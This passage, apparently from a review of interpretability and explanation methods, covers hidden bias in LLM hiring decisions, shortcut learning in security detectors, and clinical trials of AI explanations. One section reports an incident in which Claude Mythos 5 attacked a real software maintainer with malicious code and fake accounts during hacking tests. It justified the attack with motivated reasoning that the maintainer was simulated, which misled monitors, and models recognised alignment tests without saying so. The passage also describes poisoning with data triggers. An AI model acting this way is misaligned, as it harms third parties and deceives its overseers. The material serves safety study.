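A model with few hidden biases may still have biases that appear openly in its reasoning. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had few hidden biases, largely because its reasoning often discussed applicants' demographics. The filter also counted dismissals of an attribute as citing it, such as a remark that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan, so it could exclude a bias that was explicitly denied in the reasoning.

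Asking a model for reasons does not reliably make it fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural cues. Asking for a rationale reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

### Asking the model separately

Developers can also question a model about an action instead of relying on the reasoning it wrote at the time. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed how much a model's answers can differ from that reasoning. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a software maintainer who had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.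 According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5's reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out whether this belief explained the attack. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work, like those that replace the full record when it grows too long, and added as many as 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer.

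With about four added details, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 details. After a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. However, when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three models.

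A model that answers a direct question correctly may therefore not apply the same judgment during a long task. The reasoning written during the task was not reliable either. When models attacked, they considered real-world harm in their reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also argued poorly that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file.

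The clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect it arose because training had favored completing tasks. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, and much of their evidence about the reasoning is text the models wrote themselves, which the team cannot verify.

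Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. In a similar incident during Anthropic's own tests, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look legitimate. It was more useful to search for factual signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Anthropic scanned transcripts for these signs and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious.

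### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Activations can reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) combined paired résumés with an edit to the model's activations. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest Black or White, male or female applicants. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

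With simple prompts, the four open models in the main comparison had racial gaps of less than 2 points in their interview rates. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. The gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasons first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this last test, an older Claude model replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone.)

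Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black over White applicants and women over men. The language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture was a possible cause, but removing it left gaps of similar size.

Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. The reasoning contained no acknowledgment of race or gender in any of these cases. If these résumés are typical, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of acknowledgment is below 5%.

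For the open models, Karvonen and Marks calculated concept vectors for race and gender. They used a separate collection of artificial prompts and took the difference between two groups' average activations, such as those for Black- and White-associated names. After rescaling this difference to get a direction *u* of length 1, they edited each activation *v*:

v′ = v − (u · v − b)u

This is the projection from the previous section, except that the target *b* is now the midpoint between the two groups' average measurements along *u*. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), and the groups average 1 and 2 along it, so that b = 1.5. An applicant with activations (3, 1) measures 2.6, so the edit subtracts 1.1u, which leaves (2.34, 0.12). After the edit, this applicant and every other applicant measure 1.5. The software makes the edit for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text.

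In the realistic hiring tests, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5 points. In settings without bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, while Gemma-3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%.

In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks used anonymized résumés that listed membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored alumni of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. Comparing the résumés could not establish whether the models were responding to race, prestige or something else about the colleges. Neutralizing the race direction, which came from an unrelated set of prompts, substantially reduced the gap. This suggests that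 the models were inferring race, although the direction could also carry information about something correlated with race.

The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so an outside auditor could not apply it to the commercial models.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

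Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which concepts to neutralize. A method called SHIFT instead breaks the model's activations into readable features and lets a person decide which ones are irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The task is to identify a person's occupation, and a model can use gender as a shortcut because some occupations are mostly male or mostly female.

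Deleting words such as "he" and "she" does not remove this shortcut. *Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the collection, deleted the explicit signs of gender and then trained two classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. The classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time on balanced data, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

SHIFT starts with a classifier built on a language model's activations. Sparse autoencoders divide the activations into features, and software identifies the features that most affect the classifier's output. A person then reads the text that activates each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the occupation. In this experiment, some features responded to medical or academic terms, while others responded to "he" or to female names. Setting the irrelevant features to zero produces the corrected classifier.

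*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) lists SHIFT's results on a test set where gender and occupation were unrelated. The corrected classifier's answers matched the person's occupation 88.5% of the time and their gender 54.0% of the time. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time, so the corrected classifier relied little on gender.

The human judgment in SHIFT depends on features that people can understand. Marks and colleagues could not run the same procedure on individual neurons because they could not tell from the text what each neuron represented. For comparison, they let a neuron-based version use balanced data, which SHIFT did not have, to find the neurons that contributed to gender predictions. Even with understandable features, a person could keep one that looks relevant to an occupation but partly stands in for gender. The cues that remained after the gender words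 were gone suggest this risk is realistic.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which selects features by ranking them with a sparse regression. On the same task with three language models, it matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy on occupations and kept gender accuracy near 50%. It also needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, especially for large models. A person still had to identify the features related to gender.

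### Tracing behavior to training data

Neither of these edits identifies the training text that caused the model's bias. Influence functions could help, but the calculation is enormous for language models. For a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, the matrix *H* would have 49 quintillion entries. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion adjustable numbers.

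Scale also worsens the problem seen with the tagged X-rays, where no single example had much influence. If a language model learned a gender stereotype from millions of sentences, the sentences ranked most influential might be unusual examples rather than typical sources of the bias.

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, let developers screen data before training. A persona vector is a concept vector for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. To screen a training example, the software measures how far its activations differ from the original model's along that vector:

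difference = v · (a_example − a_model)

Suppose an example answer measures 2.6 along the "flattery" vector and the model's usual answer measures 0.6. The difference of 2 suggests that training on many such examples would make the model more flattering. If the usual answer already measured 2.5, the example would be less worrying. According to the textbook, this comparison can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss. Developers can also monitor the same vector while the model is in use.

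Screening with persona vectors takes much less computation than using influence functions, but someone must name the trait first, and extracting its vector can fail. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audited two open models and found traits for which the standard procedure produced no usable vector. Some of these traits became accessible when the researchers used a vector from a related version of the model that had received further training. A failed extraction therefore does not prove that a model lacks the trait. The study leaves open whether its results hold for other models or after further training, so developers should extract and test the vectors again after a major update.

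### Assessments before release

Paired prompts are usually the best first test before release when the attribute is known and the decision is clear. They work on any model that an assessor can query, and they directly measure changes in its decisions. Karvonen and Marks used them to find the hiring bias and to confirm that the internal edit had reduced it. Internal measurements are more useful when the same behavior could have different causes, especially if a model may behave well only because it recognizes a test.

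AISI encountered this problem when it ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while a newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. But the newer Anthropic models more often recognized that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as intended). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

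Reading a model's reasoning may seriously underestimate how often it recognizes an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterward about the purpose of the exercise, it said 45% of the time that the exercise was at least partly an alignment test. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, so 45% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model recognized the test during the task.

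Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, also covered cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. Failure First, in a summary of the company's safety report, gives a rate of about 29%. This figure could not come from reading the model's reasoning alone, because in these cases the reasoning does not mention the test. It could come from a measurement based on the model's activations, but that measurement would need checking on cases where developers know whether the model recognized the test. For instance, if a detector had a false alarm rate of 20% and caught 80% of real cases, a reported rate of 29% would correspond to a true rate of 15%.

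## Explanations in security systems

Security software often relies on classifiers that label network traffic, apps or voice recordings as malicious or harmless. Developers can use explanations to check whether a detector has learned to recognize attacks or only incidental patterns in its dataset, and to look for shortcuts that someone planted on purpose. Attackers have a reason to find either kind of fault before developers do.

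### Why security data contains shortcuts

Companies rarely share records of real attacks, because the records reveal customers' activity and details of the companies' networks. Researchers therefore often stage attacks in a laboratory, where a few machines launch them at known times. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined 3.6 million traffic records from a test network of internet-connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack records came from one machine. Each category also had its own recording period, so a record's source address or timestamp could reveal its label.

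Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and spurious correlations were present in 20%. The figure for spurious correlations may be too low, because the reviewers sometimes could not judge a paper that included no explanation of its model's decisions.

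The team then measured how such errors affect results. They trained an Android malware detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It found 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, a detector of the same design found only 84.6%, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the first detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, which suggests that it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Malware on Google Play may also be harder to recognize.

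Another test involved software that identifies a program's author from the code. Contestants in a programming competition had pasted the same personal templates into all their entries, often without using them. Removing the unused code from the test files lowered accuracy by 48%. Models retrained without unused code had accuracy only 6% to 7% below the original, so the original models had relied on the templates even though the task did not require them.

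The evidence is weaker for VulDeePecker, a network that detects security flaws in source code. In its training data, 115 of 116 code snippets with a buffer (a reserved block of memory) of size 32 were free of flaws. LRP often gave high relevance to the tokens that stand for numbers, and Arp and colleagues concluded that the network relied on such artifacts. However, the software replaces every number with a placeholder before the network receives the code, so the network could not have used the 32 directly. A comparison with a much simpler model is more convincing. At the same rate of false alarms, a linear classifier that counted short sequences of tokens found 96.3% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker found 81.8%. Finding flaws in this dataset evidently did not require the deeper understanding of code that VulDeePecker was meant to provide.

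### Extracting a decision tree from a network

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, which fits a decision tree to a model's answers. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. Trustee fits many trees, keeps the one that agrees most with the others, and can trim it to its main branches.

The team applied Trustee to seven published models. They identified faults in four and reported likely or potential faults in the other three. They chose models with public code and data, so these counts do not show how common such faults are in the field.

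One model was a neural network that detected whether traffic had passed through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that hides its contents. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The investigation had four steps:

1. The team rebuilt the network, which reads 784 bytes from each recorded session.
2. They fitted a tree to its answers. The tree used only bytes 43, 47 and 49, yet it gave the same answer as the network on every test case.
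3. They looked up what those bytes contained. Every non-VPN recording included an Ethernet header, which holds local addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. The missing header shifted all the later bytes. Byte 49 was therefore a protocol number, 6 or 17, in most VPN recordings, but part of a machine's hardware address in the others. The rule "17 or less means VPN" separated almost all of them.
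4. They changed the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble non-VPN traffic. If the tree described the network correctly, the network would now misclassify every VPN recording.

| Bytes changed | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect. The tree matched the network's answers but did not describe how the network reached them, so it was not faithful. The missing header altered many bytes at once, so the tree and the network could use different ones. The tree was still useful because it led the team to the fault in the data. The larger edits suggest that the network relied on the early bytes, but they also created unfamiliar inputs. Changing 128 later bytes would have been a good control.

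*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) describes this dataset as a widely adopted benchmark and warns that identifiers in its traffic may reveal which application produced the traffic.

Another of the seven models, an intrusion detector, had an F1 score of 0.999. Its tree relied on a packet field that counts down as a packet travels between networks. The staged attacks came from outside the laboratory's network and the harmless traffic came from inside, so the field showed where a packet came from. The team removed this field and other prominent ones and retrained the model, but it still scored 0.990 because it relied on other shortcuts. On traffic from a university campus, its average score was 0.28, and it detected none of 1,344 attempts to overload a server.

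Roy and Minu trained several kinds of model with and without groups of features, and their results show that an obvious shortcut may matter less than expected. Nearly all the attacks came from one address, but removing the machines' addresses lowered the F1 score of one tree-based model only from 88.4% to 88.1%. Adding timestamps to a version that used only traffic behavior raised its score from 92.6% to 99.3%. The test recordings were separate from the training recordings, but both came from the same periods, so the link between time and attack remained in the test data. Adding timestamps lowered a neural network's score from 92.6% to 84.1%.

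### Detectors of fake voices

Banks and call centers use voice recognition to confirm callers' identities, and a second system to detect computer-generated speech. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for training such detectors, real recordings began with silence and fake ones did not, according to earlier work cited in *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026).

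Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, used this dataset to measure how strongly an artificial shortcut can affect a detector. They added noise to only the real or only the fake training recordings, then tested the detector with noise on the same class or the opposite one. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech. Guessing gives 50%. A modern neural network had an equal error rate of at most 0.22% when the noise was on the same class as in training and at least 99.8% when it was on the opposite class, which shows that the network had learned to judge almost entirely by the noise. Adjusting the loudness of one class had much less effect, with error rates of 1.3% to 2.2% for the same class and 7.8% to 9.9% for the opposite class.

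The team also fitted a linear formula to the detector's scores. The average gap between real and fake speech is d + 2β when the noise marks the same class in training and testing, and d − 2β when it marks the opposite class, where *d* reflects the real difference between the classes and β the effect of the noise. With the fitted values d = 0.50 and β = 0.60, the gap is 1.70 in the first case and −0.70 in the second, which means fake speech scores higher than real speech in the second case. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the reversal but underestimates its extent.

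In voice recognition, the choice of test cases alone can change a system's measured error rate. Sahidullah and colleagues tested one system on recordings of celebrities. Its error rate was 0.11% when matching clips came from the same recording and impostors differed from the speaker in gender and country. The rate was 2.63%, about 24 times as high, when matching clips came from different recordings and impostors shared the speaker's gender and country. A system that partly compared microphones or background sounds would do well on the easier test.

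*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) added four seconds of silence or noise before or after each recording to test whether detectors use silence. For one detector, this raised a combined measure of errors by 43 to 66 times its original value. This is strong evidence that the detector is sensitive to the parts without speech, but it reads only about four seconds of audio, so silence added at the start could have pushed out most of the speech. The study also found that adding newer training data strengthened the link between silence and the label, because the new data had the same bias.

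### What security work requires of an explanation

An analyst may have to explain thousands of decisions, each based on thousands of features, while an attacker tries to interfere. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) proposed six criteria for judging explanation methods in this setting. One is accuracy, which the paper measured with a deletion test. The table lists the others.

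| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Few features have high scores | For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 features as relevant and LEMNA, a method designed for security, marked 2,048 |
| Completeness | The method works on every input | SHAP gave every feature of one harmless app a score of zero |
| Stability | Repeated runs give the same result | LEMNA ranked different features highest in two runs on the same PDF file |
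| Efficiency | The explanation arrives without delaying the analyst | LEMNA took about an hour on an app with 530,000 features |
| Robustness | An attacker cannot separate the explanation from the decision | Small changes to an input can produce a misleading explanation |

To measure sparsity, the team rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and calculated the share within a distance *r* of zero:

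MAZ(r) = ∫₋ᵣʳ h(x) dx

Here *h* is the distribution of the scores. If 95% of an app's features score between −0.1 and 0.1, then MAZ(0.1) is 0.95, and the analyst needs to inspect only the remaining 5%. A method could reach the same value by highlighting a few meaningless features, so it must also be accurate. Integrated gradients and LRP met the criteria best overall.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explanation method can meet the stability criterion simply because it keeps testing the model on unrealistic traffic. LIME's random changes to an input can create impossible traffic, such as a record with settings from a protocol it does not use. In six tests, standard LIME chose exactly the same top features every time. When the researchers changed its sampling and repaired the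 altered records to follow the network's rules, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575, where 1 is perfect.

Different methods and models also ranked features very differently, with average correlations of 0.26 to 0.31. The adapted version of DeepLIFT was much faster than the adapted LIME, taking 6.7 milliseconds per explanation compared with about 1.7 seconds. For 10,000 alerts a day, DeepLIFT would need about a minute of computing and LIME nearly five hours.

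### Finding poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter training data may poison it by pairing a chosen pattern, called a trigger, with the label the attacker wants. A model that learns this spurious correlation works normally until an input contains the trigger. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the test set usually contains no examples with the trigger.

A safeguard can accidentally create a similar weakness. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark so that others can identify their output. *The Watermark Shortcut* reports that detectors trained on watermarked fake speech and unmarked real speech learn to classify watermarked speech as fake. In one experiment, watermarking real voices raised the equal error rate from 16% to 75%.

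If a developer has an input that contains the trigger, an attribution method may highlight the trigger instead of the features that should decide the answer. Usually the developer lacks such an input and must search the training data. Clustering the attribution heatmaps within each class, as SpRAy does, can separate examples that the model classifies for an unusual reason.

Activation clustering applies the same idea to the network's activations. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, takes the examples with one label, and groups them by their activations in a late layer. Suppose 960 of 1,000 apps labeled "harmless" form one group and the other 40 form a second. The model may be classifying the 960 by their ordinary behavior and the 40 by a trigger. To check, the developer trains a new model without the 40 and runs it on them. If it classifies most of them as malicious, their labels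 are probably false. If it classifies them as harmless, they may just be an uncommon kind of app.

Both searches can fail. A legitimate subgroup can look like poisoned data, as portrait and landscape photographs formed separate clusters in the horse example. Heatmaps are likely to miss a trigger that is spread across the input, as they missed blurred backgrounds.

Interpreting a detection rate also requires knowing the number of false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, and a method finds 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 poisoned examples and 999 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged examples is poisoned. The method misses five poisoned examples, and the developer must retrain the model and test whether it still responds to the trigger. Benchmark scores measure performance only on the kinds of trigger in the benchmark. Arp and colleagues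 note that defenses against attacks on learning systems have often had limited robustness.

### Explaining alerts without giving too much away

False alarms are also a daily problem for analysts. In an example from Arp and colleagues, a detector that catches 99% of attacks still produces more false alarms than real ones, because harmless events are far more common. An explanation can help an analyst decide which alerts to investigate first. It might show that an alert depends on a sudden rise in traffic from one device, so the analyst knows which device to check. Dependence on a field that only identifies the network the traffic came from is a reason to doubt the alert.

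These benefits depend on the explanation pointing to the right feature. El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered traffic records and checked whether LIME ranked an altered feature first. It did so 6.4% of the time, or 15.2% with their proposed changes. They did not test whether analysts worked better with the explanations. An earlier review, *SoK* (2022), found that explanations in security applications were often hard to use or act on.

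Explanations can also reveal information that should stay confidential. Detailed scores show an attacker which features a detector relies on, and examples from the training data may expose customers' traffic. The review describes a trade-off between privacy, accuracy and explainability. An organization can reduce the risk by giving full explanations only to its own analysts and authorized assessors, and general reasons to outsiders. However, secrecy should not be the main protection. Arp and colleagues recommend testing security models assuming that the attacker knows how they work, and a detector that is safe only while its shortcut stays secret would fail that test.

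## What people do when shown explanations of a biased system

Many organizations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, such as a doctor who can reject a suggested diagnosis or a loan officer who can reject a suggested refusal. Explanations are meant to help by exposing bad reasons before anyone acts on them. In most experiments so far, people shown explanations did not become clearly better at rejecting wrong advice, even when the explanations made the fault visible.

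### A trial with deliberately biased models

The most direct test is a randomized trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

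The clinicians reviewed nine vignettes. The first two had no AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. Six had predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the last had advice from a hypothetical colleague. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

| Clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
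|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model and heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is consistent with anything from slight harm to recovery of almost two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The trial therefore leaves open whether the heatmaps helped, but it shows that they did not fully restore accuracy, because even with them the loss was at least 4.9 points at the same confidence level.

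University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but the model's heatmap highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, where low bone density indicates age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. Instead, clinicians often diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. Because the heatmaps revealed the fault, this result cannot be explained by unfaithful explanations, which were the problem in many earlier experiments.

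An online survey lacks the pressure and the resources of a hospital ward. Each clinician also saw only three cases with biased predictions, which left little chance to notice a pattern. A clinician who used the same model for months might get better at noticing the bias, or might stop looking at the heatmaps.

### Other clinical studies

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, which here means design flaws that could distort a study's results. Thirty-three of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians.

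In one of the eight studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made because of it were wrong. The review still counts this study among the 23 of 34 that found a positive effect on decisions. Since the prediction alone produced 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, that count partly measures the benefit of AI predictions rather than explanations.

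Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The two that found a benefit had 10 and 16 clinicians. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other presented similar past cases, so both gave clinicians something to compare. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the explanations grew more detailed.

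Ud Din and colleagues consider example-based explanations the most promising kind. The largest study behind this view had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review left a larger experiment out of its main count because people, not software, had designed the explanations. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions.

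### Wrong explanations and correct advice

Some experiments vary only the explanations, not the system's bias. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave eight clinicians a model's recommended insulin doses. With the doses and proper explanations, the clinicians' average error against an expert panel fell from 1.14 units to 0.89. With the doses alone, it was 1.01 units, not significantly different from the error with explanations.

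The researchers then made faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling which patient details went with which effects on the dose. Experts checked that these explanations made no medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians they were faulty. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially among junior doctors.

Bad explanations can evidently do harm, but the experiment does not show that the clinicians believed them. The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who recognized an explanation as nonsense could score worse for becoming less confident and moving away from the recommended dose, even though distrust would be reasonable. The doses still came from the ordinary model, so the experiment did not test whether an explanation helps people catch a wrong dose.

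*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite limitation, because the AI advice was always correct. In the study, 121 clinicians judged four cases with the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, and then four others with AI advice. Clinicians identified 10% of infected patients with the checklist and between 60% and 62% with AI.

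The checklist was a weak comparison because it gave even the infected patients only an 11% to 17% chance of strep throat, while the AI reported "positive". The study also had no group that received AI advice alone. The closest group saw the system's overall performance figures instead of an explanation of each case. It identified 62% of infected patients, as many as the group that saw similar examples and slightly more than the group that saw each feature's contribution, so the gain cannot be attributed to explanations. The AI's advice was never wrong, so the clinicians had no errors to catch.

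### Loans, parole and other decisions

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) found that noticing a bias did not necessarily lead people to correct for it. They trained a model to be biased against women and asked members of the public to predict which loan applicants would repay on time. For some participants, the profiles and the model used gender directly. For others, both used the applicant's university instead, with attendance at a women's college as a proxy for gender.

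Explanations that showed each feature's influence helped people recognize the direct bias but not the indirect one. In both cases, people who saw explanations agreed more with the model's biased predictions. Disclosure worked better for the indirect bias. Participants recognized the unfairness more often and gave women more favorable predictions after the researchers told them which universities were linked to women and that the model treated the groups unequally. The disclosure always came in the second half of the experiment, so practice may explain some of the change.

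In a more recent experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal training made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic directly showing the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Decisions with the graphic were fairer than unaided ones, but only marginally fairer than those with recommendations alone. The bias values came from a random number generator and the recommendations were balanced across groups, so participants had no biased advice to correct, though the graphic may have made them more careful about ethnicity.

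*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This pattern can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose people responded the same way to the tag-only X-ray model from the first section, which is right 95% of the time. Explanations would raise their overall accuracy from 68.4% to 72.8%, but lower it from 40.0% to 37.7% for untagged ill patients, whom the model always classifies as healthy. If a trial reported only the overall accuracy, the explanations would look like a success.

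People can still correct some bias in practice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, found that AI recommendations scored at most 0.699 for gender fairness. After recruiters chose from those recommendations, the score was 0.791, close to the 0.813 for candidates they found by searching manually. These figures measure human oversight as a whole and do not isolate the effect of explanations.

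### Why people follow biased advice

Overreliance means following an AI system when it is wrong. It can happen even when the system gives no explanation, as the 11.3-point loss in the JAMA trial shows. Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations often fail to prevent it.

People may take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier work found that people tend to believe long, plausible written explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance, largely on wrong predictions, and barely changed accuracy. This mechanism is less convincing for the JAMA trial, where clinicians who saw heatmaps did no worse with the biased model than those who saw none.

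Checking explanations also takes effort. Suppose 5% of predictions are wrong, and checking an explanation takes one minute and reveals half of the errors. An operator then spends an average of 40 minutes per error found, and a busy operator may reasonably stop checking. An eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

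Explanations that are easier to verify might reduce this problem. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), people followed wrong advice no more often when explanations pointed to relevant parts of the evidence than when they got no explanation. The researchers suggest that such explanations make contradictions easier to spot, but warn that selectively chosen evidence could be highly persuasive.

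Lack of training is another likely cause. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants in the JAMA trial did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. To recognize bias when a heatmap highlights bones, a person must know that the colors mark what the model used, that bone density reveals age, and that age alone does not establish pneumonia. Without all three facts, they may see the heatmap as a harmless technical detail.

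Experience with AI may help, but it does not protect people from every kind of misleading explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations misled people without AI experience in 73.3% of cases and people with experience in 36.9%. Bar charts misled the experienced group in 59.0% of cases. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that training would produce the same improvement.

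### How to test whether explanations help

A useful trial would include a model that is wrong for an identifiable group of cases and would randomly assign operators to different kinds of support. For a model that reports pneumonia too often in older patients, the groups could be:

| Operators see | Purpose of the group |
|---|---|
| No AI | Measures unaided accuracy |
| Predictions only | Measures the harm from biased advice |
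| Predictions and explanations | Measures what explanations add |
| Predictions and a plain warning about older patients | Tests whether stating the fault works better |
| Predictions and the model's accuracy by age group | Tests whether operators can use performance figures instead |

The last two groups matter because an operator who sees an explanation has to infer a fault that the developer may already have measured. The loan experiment made a similar comparison, but its participants were members of the public.

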